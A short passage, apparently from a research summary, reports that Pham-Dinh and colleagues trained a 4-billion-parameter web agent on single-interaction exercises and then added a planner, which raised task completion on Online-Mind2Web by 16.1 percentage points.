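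Pham-Dinh and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short exercises, each practising one kind of interaction. Its success rate on single interactions on unfamiliar sites rose by 24.9 percentage points, but the gain did not carry over to whole tasks until they added a planner that divided each task into single interactions. The combined agent completed 16.1 percentage points more of the Online-Mind2Web tasks than before, though the planner may account for some of that gain.
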